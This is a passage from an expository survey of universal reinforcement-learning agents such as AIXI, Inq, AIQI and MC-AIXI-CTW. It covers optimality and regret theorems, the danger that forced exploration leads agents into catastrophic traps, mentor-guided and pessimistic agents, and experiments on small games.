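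AIXI's class contains the mixture $\xi$, so a designer can avoid most of this loss by giving $\xi$ a large prior weight. With a weight of 0.99, the agent draws $\xi$ 99 percent of the time and then acts like AIXI. Raising the weight toward 1 can bring the agent's Legg-Hutter intelligence as close to the maximum as the designer likes.

### Regret when mistakes are recoverable

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best it can still do from its present position, however it got there. *Regret* compares it with a policy that was right from the beginning:

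$$R_m(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_\mu\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\right].$$

The regret $R_m$ is the expected undiscounted reward that the agent loses in its first $m$ steps compared with the best policy. If the regret is *sublinear*, meaning that $R_m/m$ goes to zero, the agent's average reward approaches that of the best policy. No agent can guarantee sublinear regret in every environment, since one wrong action can lead into a trap where the agent loses a fixed amount of reward at every later step.

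Leike and colleagues therefore assume *recoverability*:

$$\sup_{\pi}\,\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu\bigl[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\bigr] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\bigl[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\bigr]\Bigr| \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

Every agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean, including Thompson sampling, has sublinear regret under two assumptions. The first is that the agent can recover from mistakes, so that even if it has followed the worst possible policy until step $t$, switching to the optimal policy then gives nearly the same value as having followed the optimal policy from the start. The second is that the discount weights are positive and decreasing, and the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

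Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the discounting. Suppose that after a mistake the agent must walk ten steps without reward to return to a place that gives reward 1 at every step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the walk lowers the agent's value by 0.65 at any age, so the environment is not recoverable. Leike and colleagues suggest the discount $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, whose effective horizon for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is about 940 steps at age 10,000 and 9,200 at age one million. With this discount, the same walk lowers value by about 0.05 at age 10,000 and 0.005 at age one million.

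Sublinear regret does not imply asymptotic optimality. The earlier bandit agent that tests the worse arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has sublinear regret, but it falls short of the optimum again at every test.

### Inq and strong optimality

BayesExp and Thompson sampling both commit to a course of action for an entire horizon, so their value can drop each time they explore. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues constructed Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), which is strongly asymptotically optimal for bounded horizons. Inq instead decides at every step whether to keep exploring.

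Inq considers exploratory *expeditions* of every length $m$. An expedition is a plan for the next $m$ steps, chosen to maximize the expected information gain. At each step the agent may start a new expedition or take the next action of one that could have started $k$ steps earlier, for any $k < m$. It chooses that action with probability

$$\rho = \min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}\right\},$$

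where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the information gain expected from the whole expedition at its start, and $\eta$ is a constant that sets how much the agent explores. The first term keeps the probabilities for all $m$ and $k$ from adding up to more than 1. With the remaining probability, Inq takes AIXI's action.

At each step, the agent chooses to follow a three-step expedition with probability at most $1/36$, so it makes all three choices needed to complete the expedition with probability at most 1 in 46,656. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because if the agent had to finish long expeditions, its value would drop sharply infinitely often.

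In the earlier example, if $\eta = 1$ and the environment with doors has weight 0.01, Inq takes $\alpha$ with probability at least 0.08 when a door opens. The probability is the same at every later door, however long the agent has waited, because it learns nothing from missing one. It therefore goes through a door eventually, with probability 1.

The proof starts from the limited amount of information in the prior. From any step on, the agent completes the best $m$-step expedition with probability at least $\rho^m$, and the expedition's expected gain is at least $\rho/\eta$. It can thus expect to gain at least $\rho^{m+1}/\eta$. If $\rho$ did not go to zero, these gains would add up to an infinite amount, which is impossible if the prior has finite entropy. (Cohen and colleagues make sure of this with the weights $2^{-K(\nu)(1+\varepsilon)}$, rescaled to add up to 1.)

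So the expected information gain of every expedition goes to zero. The mixture's predictions therefore become accurate for all $m$-step plans, including those the agent never carries out. AIXI has no such guarantee for the actions it avoids. Inq can then choose a nearly optimal action, and random exploration rarely interrupts it because its total probability of exploring also goes to zero.

The horizon must be bounded because the predictions become accurate for each fixed $m$ separately. With a growing horizon, the number of steps that matter might increase faster than the agent learns to predict them. Cohen and colleagues suspect that Inq would fail in that case. More tentatively, they suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in this class.

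### Self-AIXI and AIQI

All the agents so far still calculate optimal policies, and for that they must search through possible future actions. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed an agent in 2023 that predicts its own actions instead. Self-AIXI has a mixture $\zeta$ over policies as well as the mixture $\xi$ over environments, and it updates both as it acts. At each step it chooses

$$a^* \in \arg\max_a\, Q^\zeta_\xi(h_{<t}, a),$$

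where $Q^\zeta_\xi(h_{<t},a)$ is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. Unlike AIXI, Self-AIXI chooses only the present action and averages over everything later. As its choices improve, its predictions about itself improve too, and the values based on them rise.

*A Model-Free Universal AI*, by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, also removes the model of the environment. Its agent is called AIQI, for "Universal AI with Q-Induction", where Q is the usual letter for the value of an action. AIQI applies Bayesian prediction directly to the *return*, which is the discounted reward over the next $H$ steps. After every history, it estimates the return that would follow each action. It then takes the action with the highest estimate, or chooses at random with a fixed probability $\tau$.

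The agent learns an action's return only $H$ steps later, so it cannot use the returns from the steps just before step 1,000 to predict the return at step 1,000. Kim and Lee solve this by writing returns into the history only at every $N$-th step, with $N \geq H$. If $H = 66$ and $N = 104$, the predictor for step 1,000 uses the returns from steps 896, 792 and so on, which are all complete by then. The agent needs 104 such predictors, one for each possible starting point.

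### What AIQI guarantees

For any $\varepsilon > 0$, a designer can choose AIQI's parameters so that it is *strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal*, meaning that with probability 1 its shortfall eventually stays below any given number greater than $\varepsilon$. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, AIQI meets this standard if it explores with probability 0.001, rounds returns down to multiples of 0.001 and uses the values of $H$ and $N$ above.

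An agent's predictions are accurate only on its own path, but AIQI takes every action with probability at least $\tau/|\mathcal{A}|$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. It therefore has a positive probability of following any short sequence of actions, so its predictions must become accurate for all such sequences. The action it prefers is then nearly the best one, given how it will act later.

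This does not yet make the whole policy nearly optimal, because the agent's later actions might be poor. Kim and Lee bound the shortfall at one step by the loss from the present choice plus $\gamma$ times the expected shortfall at the next step. Applying the bound repeatedly gives a discounted sum of these losses. In the example, rounding, the limited horizon and random exploration together cause a loss of at most 0.006 per step, for a discounted total of at most 0.06. Prediction errors add at most 0.02 once they are small enough, and everything beyond the steps covered by the argument adds at most another 0.02. The total is therefore at most 0.1.

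AIQI also becomes $\varepsilon$-optimal under the mixture $\xi$. AIXI is exactly optimal under $\xi$ but doesn't become optimal in every environment. The results differ because the two agents reach different histories. AIQI gives up reward to run experiments that AIXI would not, and after these experiments the mixture's predictions have little remaining error.

The theorem depends on a *grain of truth*, which means that AIQI's predictor must give positive weight to the true probabilities of AIQI's returns. Those probabilities depend on AIQI's future actions, which depend on the predictor. This condition is stronger than AIXI's, whose hypothesis class need only contain the true environment. The stronger condition can be satisfied with a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. The proof also requires a bounded horizon, which geometric or faster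 discounting provides.

AIQI gives up one of AIXI's guarantees. Hutter's self-optimizing theorem allows a Bayesian agent to learn from another policy's history if that history makes optimal behaviour possible. AIQI may learn the wrong lesson from such a history, as an example based on Kim and Lee's proof shows. In each two-step episode:

- taking action 1 twice gives a reward of 1 at the end
- taking action 1 and then something else gives 0
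- starting with any other action gives 0.3.

Suppose the other policy, after taking action 1 first, takes it again only 15 percent of the time. Episodes that begin with action 1 then have an average reward of 0.15, so AIQI learns to prefer a different first action. An agent with a model of the environment could predict that taking action 1 twice gives a reward of 1, but AIQI predicts returns under the behaviour it has observed, not under the best behaviour available. When AIQI chooses its own actions, its experience comes to reflect those choices, and the optimality theorem applies.

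The same method of proof also fixes a problem in the theory of Self-AIXI. Cole Wyeth pointed out in 2025 that Catt and colleagues had relied on unjustified assumptions to prove that Self-AIXI is asymptotically optimal. Kim and Lee make Self-AIXI choose at random with probability $\tau$, which makes its predictions become accurate even for actions it would otherwise avoid. They prove asymptotic $\varepsilon$-optimality for this agent without those assumptions. The agent's class of policies must still contain its own policy, and $\varepsilon$ depends on $\tau$ because the agent never stops exploring.

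### How long the limit may take

None of these theorems gives a time by which the agent will be close to optimal. In the example with doors, Inq may need about a dozen attempts on average. The doors open at powers of two, so the twelfth opens only after about two million steps. AIQI's random exploration takes $\alpha$ at a door with probability 0.0005. If its estimates did not favor $\alpha$, it would need about 2,000 doors, the last of which would open around step $2^{2{,}009}$.

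No computable function of the length of the environment's program bounds the time an agent needs to learn. Suppose $\alpha$ begins to lead to a better reward when some program $p$ halts. This environment is computable, because it can run $p$ alongside the agent. Until $p$ halts, it looks the same as an environment in which $\alpha$ is always bad. An agent that has learned to avoid $\alpha$ in that environment will fall short in this one right after $p$ halts. Its learning time therefore exceeds the running time of $p$, and no computable function of a program's length bounds such running times.

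Leike and colleagues also think concrete convergence rates are probably impossible for classes this large. In a bandit with $K$ arms, by contrast, the best possible worst-case regret over $T$ steps grows in proportion to $\sqrt{KT}$. With 10 arms and a million steps, that square root is about 3,200, or roughly 0.3 percent of the steps.

The proofs can also require extremely accurate predictions before their guarantees apply. In the example, AIQI has two actions and explores with probability 0.001, so the probability that it follows a given sequence of 39 actions purely by exploration is about $10^{-129}$. Kim and Lee's argument applies only once AIQI's prediction error has fallen to about that level. AIQI might do well much earlier, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

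These agents also cannot be computable if they are to become optimal in the limit in every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues note that the argument against computable deterministic policies extends to random ones. An environment can calculate the probability of each action and reward one the agent is unlikely to take. With two actions, the agent then earns no more than about half the available reward.

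| Agent | Guarantee | Condition on the horizon | Computability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 agent | Weak asymptotic optimality in computable deterministic environments | Geometric discounting | Incomputable |
| BayesExp | Weak asymptotic optimality in computable stochastic environments | Must grow more slowly than the agent's age | Generally not limit computable; Leike and Hutter's variant is |
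| Thompson sampling | Asymptotic optimality in mean; sublinear regret if mistakes are recoverable | None for optimality; for regret, must grow more slowly than the agent's age | Incomputable for all computable environments |
| Inq | Strong asymptotic optimality in computable stochastic environments | Bounded | Incomputable; computable for some smaller classes, such as finite ones |
| Self-AIXI with random exploration | Asymptotic $\varepsilon$-optimality, if its class of policies contains its own | Proved for geometric discounting | Incomputable for all computable environments |
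| AIQI | Strong asymptotic $\varepsilon$-optimality, given a grain of truth | Bounded | Incomputable for all computable environments |

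## The danger of exploring everything

An agent in a trap counts as asymptotically optimal because the standard measures it only against what it could still achieve from there. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that this makes the standard unsuitable for high-stakes tasks, since a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

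An agent may even have to enter a trap to be asymptotically optimal. Suppose it earns 0.5 at every step and has never pulled a certain lever. Pulling the lever brings a reward of 1 forever in one environment (heaven) and 0 forever in another (hell). In heaven, an agent that never pulls the lever stays 0.5 below the optimum, so an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually pull it with probability 1, even if it considers heaven a one-in-a-million possibility. Both environments give the same percepts until then, so the agent also pulls the lever with probability 1 in hell. It earns nothing from then on, but its shortfall is zero because no policy can earn more after the lever is pulled.

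### Why the agent must try everything

Cohen and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind in 2020. It concerns events that are *accessible infinitely often*. An event has this property if there are

- a situation that keeps recurring and that a program can recognize from the history,
- a computable plan of some fixed length $k$, and
- a probability $\varepsilon > 0$ such that carrying out the plan from that situation always causes the event with at least this probability.

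For example, a robot may pass a staircase every day, and each attempt to roll down it has a 1 percent chance of destroying the robot.

The theorem also needs the *No Heaven* assumption about the true environment $\mu$:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) < 1 \quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

In the long run, the agent's value must stay below 1 by some margin, though the agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often. For instance, with $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that gets 1 on nine of every ten steps and 0 on the tenth never has a value above 0.95.

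Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try every computable plan infinitely often in every recognizable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose a plan consists of a single action $\alpha$, and the agent takes $\alpha$ in the situation only $n$ times. Let $\nu$ be an environment that copies $\mu$ until an agent takes $\alpha$ in that situation for the $(n+1)$th time, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. This environment is computable, and the agent receives the same percepts in it as in $\mu$. Whenever the situation recurs, taking $\alpha$ in $\nu$ is worth 1, while the agent's own value stays below 1 by a fixed margin. The agent is therefore not strongly asymptotically optimal.

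The result extends to longer plans by induction. If the agent completes the first $k-1$ steps of a plan infinitely often, the same argument applies to the last step.

The robot must therefore try the stairs again and again. Its chance of surviving 500 attempts is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7 percent, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. In general, with probability 1, every event either happens or is accessible only finitely many times. Applying this to the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that its destruction has become inaccessible.

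They prove a slightly weaker theorem for weakly optimal agents, which requires the dangerous situation to recur *regularly*, meaning that it takes up a positive share of all steps in the long run. A staircase that appears at every hundredth step qualifies, but one that appears only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on does not, because an agent can ignore it and still be weakly optimal.

Agents designed for sublinear regret in ergodic environments were already known to fall into traps if there are any. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement, since past mistakes don't count against the agent, but an agent that meets it faces the same danger.

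### How much the theorem covers

The No Heaven assumption excludes environments in which the agent eventually receives nearly the maximum reward permanently. A designer could create such an environment by promising the agent full reward forever, and the agent could then stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues point out that this would basically freeze its policy. They also say that Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling try everything whether or not the assumption holds.

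The same is true of AIQI, whose random exploration never stops. If one of the available actions is fatal at every step, and AIQI takes each action with a probability of at least 0.0005, as in the earlier example, it will survive for at most about 2,000 steps on average.

The theorem holds for every event, so it applies however destruction is defined. Destruction could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that later percepts no longer depend on the agent's actions. Someone might reject both definitions, for example because the agent has arranged for a copy of itself to carry on elsewhere, but the proof would also apply to the definition they prefer. The theorem covers fortunate events too. It gives no time limit for an event to happen, so an agent with a limited working life might never be destroyed.

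"Incapacitated" is more open to dispute. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world would normally be able to destroy itself, so it would have to lose a huge amount of ability to have no means of doing so. They concede that the word would not fit a chess program, but it does not fit every advanced agent either. If an agent keeps improving its defences so that the chance of any plan of fixed length destroying it shrinks towards zero, that chance eventually falls below any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The agent's destruction is then inaccessible by definition, although the agent may be more capable than before.

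### Assuming that every mistake can be undone

Most of reinforcement learning, like Hutter's positive result for Markov decision processes, avoids the problem by assuming an ergodic environment, where the agent can always return to an earlier state. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) calls the condition quite restrictive and describes a milder one that also lets the agent learn the optimal policy quickly. The milder condition requires that the agent can leave every state and return to those the optimal policy keeps visiting. This condition still fails if there are "fatal states" with no exit.

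Another common approach divides time into episodes. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two versions. In one, the agent returns to its starting state after each episode. In the other, it does not, but its performance is measured taking the results of earlier episodes as given, so it can enter a trap and still score well. Kosoy notes that algorithms built to do well by such measures in general classes of environments have a random exploration phase, which eventually leads them into every trap they encounter.

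Outside games and simulators, these assumptions can be dangerously wrong. Cohen and colleagues compare them with the assumption that noise follows a bell curve. Algorithms built on that assumption often do only slightly worse on real noise, but an algorithm built on the assumption that every mistake is reversible can fail catastrophically, because it doesn't account for mistakes that can't be undone.

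### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that does not explore by itself. It has a mentor, who may be a human or an existing program that the designers trust. At each step, Mentee either takes the action that is best under its own beliefs, as AIXI would, or lets the mentor choose. The probability that it defers to the mentor is

$$\sum_{m\geq 1}\frac{q_{m,0}+q_{m,1}+\dots+q_{m,m-1}}{m^2(m+1)}, \qquad\text{where } q_{m,k} = \min\bigl(1,\ \eta\, I_{m,k}/m\bigr).$$

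Here $I_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from watching the mentor act for $m$ steps, and $\eta$ sets how readily Mentee defers to the mentor. The sum omits values of $k$ that reach back before the first step. The rule resembles Inq's, but Inq follows the most informative plan it can find, however dangerous, while Mentee learns only from what the mentor chooses to do. The information Mentee counts includes what it learns about the mentor's policy.

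If the horizon is bounded, Mentee has two guarantees. With probability 1, its probability of deferring goes to zero, and

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\bigl(V^{\text{Mentee}}_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\text{mentor}}_\mu(h_{<t})\bigr) \;\geq\; 0.$$

In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor would from the same history. Its prior contains a finite amount of information, so watching the mentor eventually teaches it almost nothing more. By then, it accurately predicts the results of both the mentor's policy and its own. If the mentor's policy were clearly better, Mentee would see this and change its behaviour.

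Mentee's exploration is safe, but Mentee may still enter a trap while following its own best plan, if it generalizes badly from what it has seen. The guarantee would still hold, because it compares Mentee's value with the mentor's from the present history onward, and in a trap the mentor would earn nothing either. Plaut and colleagues raise this objection to both mentor-guided agents and asymptotic optimality.

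Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell had a 0.2 probability of containing a dispenser and a 0.2 probability of containing a trap. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, while entering a trap gave −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. All the learning agents used an approximate planner that looked six steps ahead. The results are averages over 20 runs.

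Mentee earned more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and its own mentor, although it deferred to the mentor on only about 6.7 percent of steps. The other three learners explored until they fell into traps. A trap gives −30 reward per step, so one fall outweighs any reward from the dispensers, and the result mostly reflects which agents avoided the traps. The design also favoured Mentee, because its mentor knew every danger and behaved in a way that Mentee's hypotheses allowed for. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can learn from a safe but aimless mentor and then outperform it.

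### Pessimism about anything new

Mentee's own plans can be unsafe because it maximizes an average, in which a small chance of disaster may count for little. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that prepares for the worst case instead:

1. It ranks the environments by their current weight and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a share $\beta$ of its beliefs, such as 95 percent.
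2. It judges each policy by its lowest value in any of these environments and selects the policy for which this lowest value is highest.
3. It defers to a mentor if the worst-case value of every policy is 0. Otherwise it draws an environment and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and defers if the mentor would do better there than the selected policy's worst case, by more than a random margin.

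This agent has the same two guarantees as Mentee, and also one about safety. Let $E$ be any event that a program can recognize within certain limits on time and memory. The agent's class then contains an environment $\mu_E$ that copies the true one until $E$ happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. As long as $\mu_E$ is among the environments that the agent considers, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent itself ever causes $E$ for the first time is at most

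$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior weight of $\mu_E$. The designers don't have to describe $E$, or even to have thought of it.

A dogmatic prior uses the same kind of environment, in which the agent goes to hell if it leaves a fixed policy. This one arbitrary hypothesis dominates the agent's beliefs. The pessimistic agent guards against every unprecedented event that would be disastrous in some environment with enough weight, and relies on the mentor to show which of these events are safe.

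A small bound requires extreme pessimism. If $w(\mu_E)$ is one in a million, the bound falls to 1 percent only when $\beta = 0.99999999$. A long period in which the mentor chooses every action can help by raising the weight of the true environment. But if the program for $\mu_E$ is ten bits longer than the one for the true environment, $\beta$ must still be about 0.99999.

The protection also ends once $E$ has happened. If the mentor has taken a dangerous shortcut once without harm, the theorem no longer rules out the agent taking it. The same applies to beneficial events, so the agent will probably never be the first to do something new and useful. It can still choose among familiar actions better than the mentor does. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives $1/2$. However pessimistic the agent is, it takes the better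 action more than half the time in the long run.

### Counting the cost from the beginning

Regret, unlike asymptotic optimality, includes what an agent loses by entering a trap. No agent can keep its regret sublinear in every environment by itself, but Kosoy showed that an agent can achieve sublinear regret with help from an advisor. The agent uses a form of Thompson sampling, but delegates to the advisor unless it is sure that the next action is safe. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least some fixed probability of taking an optimal action in every state.

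Ignoring constant factors, the agent's regret is at most $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$, and it delegates about $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ times. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, it loses at most 1,000 of a possible total reward of 10,000, or 10 percent, and delegates about 10 times. With $\gamma = 0.99999999$, it loses at most 1 percent and delegates about 100 times. The agent therefore approaches optimal behaviour as $\gamma$ approaches 1, even if the advisor is mediocre. Kosoy's proof covers only a finite number of hypotheses, states and actions, and the constants grow quickly with the number of hypotheses.

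Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in unrestricted settings, an algorithm either queries its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. This is consistent with the pessimistic agent's guarantee, because that guarantee weakens as the prior weight of $\mu_E$ falls and so gives no single bound for all dangers.

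The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues therefore adds an assumption called *local generalization*: what the mentor does in one state works about as well in similar states. When their agent considers an action, it measures the distance from the current state to the nearest state in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the agent asks again. They score the agent by comparing its total reward with the mentor's from the same starting state, so an agent that goes to hell while its mentor goes to heaven gets the worst possible score.

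They prove that both the regret and the number of queries over $T$ steps grow no faster than about

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. To their knowledge, it is the first such guarantee for infinitely many states and irreversible mistakes. For a million steps and $n = 1$, the formula gives about 32,000 queries, leaving out constants. For $n = 10$ it gives about 530,000, more than half of all steps.

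Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It must measure the distances between states perfectly and observe the whole state. AIXI's class of environments allows neither, because it includes some in which a familiar action becomes fatal at some step without visible warning.

### Too little exploration or too much

If AIXI is certain that the lever leads to either heaven or hell, it pulls the lever only if it considers heaven more likely. Cohen and colleagues find it reasonable that such an agent stops exploring at some point, and they give an example with $\gamma = 0.9$. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a probability of one half to it always giving 0. Trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.5875, so the agent should explore. If a try at step 100 fails,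 the probability that the action will ever give a reward drops to $1/103$. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent should stop.

One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump to find out. He never did, though it bothered him that he might be missing out on something all his life.

Avoiding an action is reasonable when the agent has sound beliefs about its danger. Under a dogmatic prior, however, AIXI can also avoid harmless actions and never learn that they are harmless. Leike and Hutter suggest adding an exploration component to AIXI as a remedy for bad priors. This works well if mistakes are reversible, but if they are not, the agent will eventually try actions that cause permanent harm. It cannot safely find out by experiment which kind of world it is in, so it must learn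 this from a mentor or have it built into its prior.

Cohen and colleagues note that parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that a mistake may break the child's arm but not its neck. By the time this protection ends, the child should know enough to judge which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to try. An artificial agent could likewise explore freely where its designers can undo the damage, and afterwards act on its beliefs. This works only if the dangers outside resemble something the agent met while protected.

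## Computable versions of AIXI and experiments with them

Hutter described the first computable version of AIXI, called AIXI*tl*, in the 2000 report that introduced AIXI. AIXI*tl* considers only programs of at most $l$ bits and gives each of them at most $t$ computing steps per decision.

### AIXI*tl*

Each program reads the history and outputs an action together with a number $w$, which rates the value the program will achieve in the universal mixture. AIXI*tl* could simply run all the programs and follow the one with the highest rating, but then a program that always outputs the maximum rating would win every time. It therefore accepts a program $p$ only if it finds a proof that the ratings of $p$ are never too high:

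$$w^p(h) \;\leq\; V^p_\xi(h) \quad\text{for every history } h.$$

The agent works as follows:

1. Before its first action, it goes through all proofs of up to $n$ bits in some formal system and lists the programs for which a proof establishes this inequality.
2. It removes programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. At every step, it runs the remaining programs on the history for up to $t$ computing steps each. A program that has not finished by then gets the rating 0.
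4. It takes the action of the program with the highest rating.

Hutter proved AIXI*tl* optimal in the sense that, after every history, it follows a program whose rating is at least as high as that of any program within the three limits. This does not guarantee the highest reward, because a program's rating can be lower than the value it will achieve. If one program will achieve a value of 0.9 but has a rating of 0.4, and another has a value and a rating of 0.5, AIXI*tl* follows the second.

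Each decision takes on the order of $t \times 2^l$ computing steps. With $l = 100$ bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word, and $t = 1{,}000$, that is about $10^{33}$ steps. A computer running $10^{18}$ steps per second would need 40 million years to choose a single action, and every extra bit doubles the time. The search for proofs takes additional time. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, call such algorithms impractical in general, although brute-force search is feasible in tiny domains such as repeated games with two moves per player.

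### A prior that defeats the proofs

AIXI*tl* also has a weakness that AIXI does not share. In his thesis, Leike constructs a universal machine for which the formal system cannot prove the statements AIXI*tl* relies on. No useful rating passes the test, so AIXI*tl* has no basis for choosing an action. Leike calls the resulting prior the Gödel prior, after Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove some true statements.

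One example is a simple machine that checks all proofs of up to $N$ bits for a contradiction in the formal system before it runs any program. It would stop without output if it found one, but if the system is consistent, it finds none and runs the program as usual. Every program then has the same output and weight as on an ordinary machine, so AIXI's behavior doesn't change.

But a proof that some action brings any reward must first show that the check finds no contradiction. For a large enough $N$, going through the check step by step makes the proof longer than AIXI*tl* allows. The proof can't skip these steps by proving the system consistent, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Raising the limits of AIXI*tl* helps against this machine, but not against one with a larger $N$.

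### Context trees in place of all programs

Veness and colleagues gave up both the proofs and the universal class in their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, which they describe as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. Like AIXI, it learns with a Bayesian mixture and plans by searching through possible futures, but its versions of both take much less computation.

The agent encodes its history as a string of bits. Its hypotheses are *prediction suffix trees*, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones. In one such tree, if the last bit is 1, the next bit has a fixed probability of being 1. If the last bit is 0, that probability takes one of two other values, depending on the bit before it.

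As with AIXI, simpler hypotheses get more weight. The code for a tree has a 1 for every branching point and a 0 for every end point shallower than the maximum depth. With a maximum depth of 3, the tree just described has the five-digit code 10100, so its prior weight is $2^{-5}$, or $1/32$. A tree that ignores the past has the code 0 and a weight of $1/2$.

The agent learns the probabilities by counting. If an end point has seen $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, its probability for another one is

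$$\frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}.$$

This is $1/2$ before any data and 0.875 after three ones in a row.

There are 458,330 trees with a maximum depth of 5, and the number roughly squares with each further level. Veness and colleagues used depths from 32 to 96, so the agent cannot treat the trees one by one. An algorithm called context tree weighting (CTW) calculates the exact average over all of them with a single large tree. For a node $n$ above the maximum depth, the weighted probability of the bits seen there is

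$$P^n = \tfrac12\,P^n_{\text{count}} + \tfrac12\,P^{n0}P^{n1}.$$

The first term covers the case where the context so far is enough to predict the next bit, and $P^n_{\text{count}}$ is computed from the counts at this node. The second term covers the case where one more bit of context matters, and is the product of the results for that bit's two possible values. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path through the tree, so with a depth of 5 the algorithm updates six nodes instead of 458,330 hypotheses.

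If the next percept depends only on a fixed number of recent steps and the environment's rules never change, this mixture's total squared prediction error grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. If the agent can also recover from any mistake, Hutter's self-optimizing theorem suggests that its average reward approaches the best possible. Veness and colleagues concede that this argument is not completely rigorous, because the theorem covers only countable classes of models and their class is uncountable.

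### Planning by sampling

Exact planning takes too much computation even when the model's predictions are quick to compute. In a 4-by-4 grid with four moves and two possible percepts, looking 12 steps ahead means considering $8^{12}$ futures, or about 69 billion. MC-AIXI-CTW instead uses Monte Carlo tree search to sample a few hundred futures from its model, trying promising actions more often. Its estimates converge to the exact values given enough time.

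The planner looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead in the experiments, so it could not account for any benefit of exploration that came later. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent act at random with a probability that started between 0.9 and 0.9999 and decreased over time. Most of the agent's early exploration came from this fixed schedule, whereas AIXI explores only when doing so maximizes its expected reward.

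### The test games

Veness and colleagues first let the agent learn with forced exploration, then switched exploration off and measured its average reward over 5,000 steps. To find out how much the tree search contributed, they repeated the test with a simpler planner that tries each action, follows it with random actions and compares the average rewards.

| Game | Average reward per step | With the simpler planner | Steps of experience | Search time per step |
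|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d maze | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
| Cheese maze | 1.28 | 1.25 | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger | 1.12 | 1.11 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended tiger | 3.97 | −0.97 | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
| 4-by-4 grid | 0.24 | 0.24 | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.60 | 0.59 | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.25 | 0.20 | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| Kuhn poker | 0.06 | 0.06 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

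These scores are optimal or close to it. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the best possible average against this opponent is $1/18$, or about 0.056. The agent matched or beat two earlier general learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every game used to compare them.

The search mattered most in the extended tiger problem. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. The agent can listen for the tiger only while sitting but must stand up before it can open a door, so it has to plan several steps in the right order.

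Rock-paper-scissors also rewards planning. The opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again. Against a random move, every choice has an expected reward of 0, but only scissors can lose to rock. The best strategy is therefore to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then play paper for a certain win. This strategy averages exactly 0.25 per step, which is also what the agent scored. A player who plays paper after the opponent wins with rock, but otherwise chooses at random, averages only 0.1.

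The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ possible states, in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. It sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in view. The model class may explain this, because each step adds 26 bits to the history and the trees use only about the last 96 bits, which is fewer than four steps.

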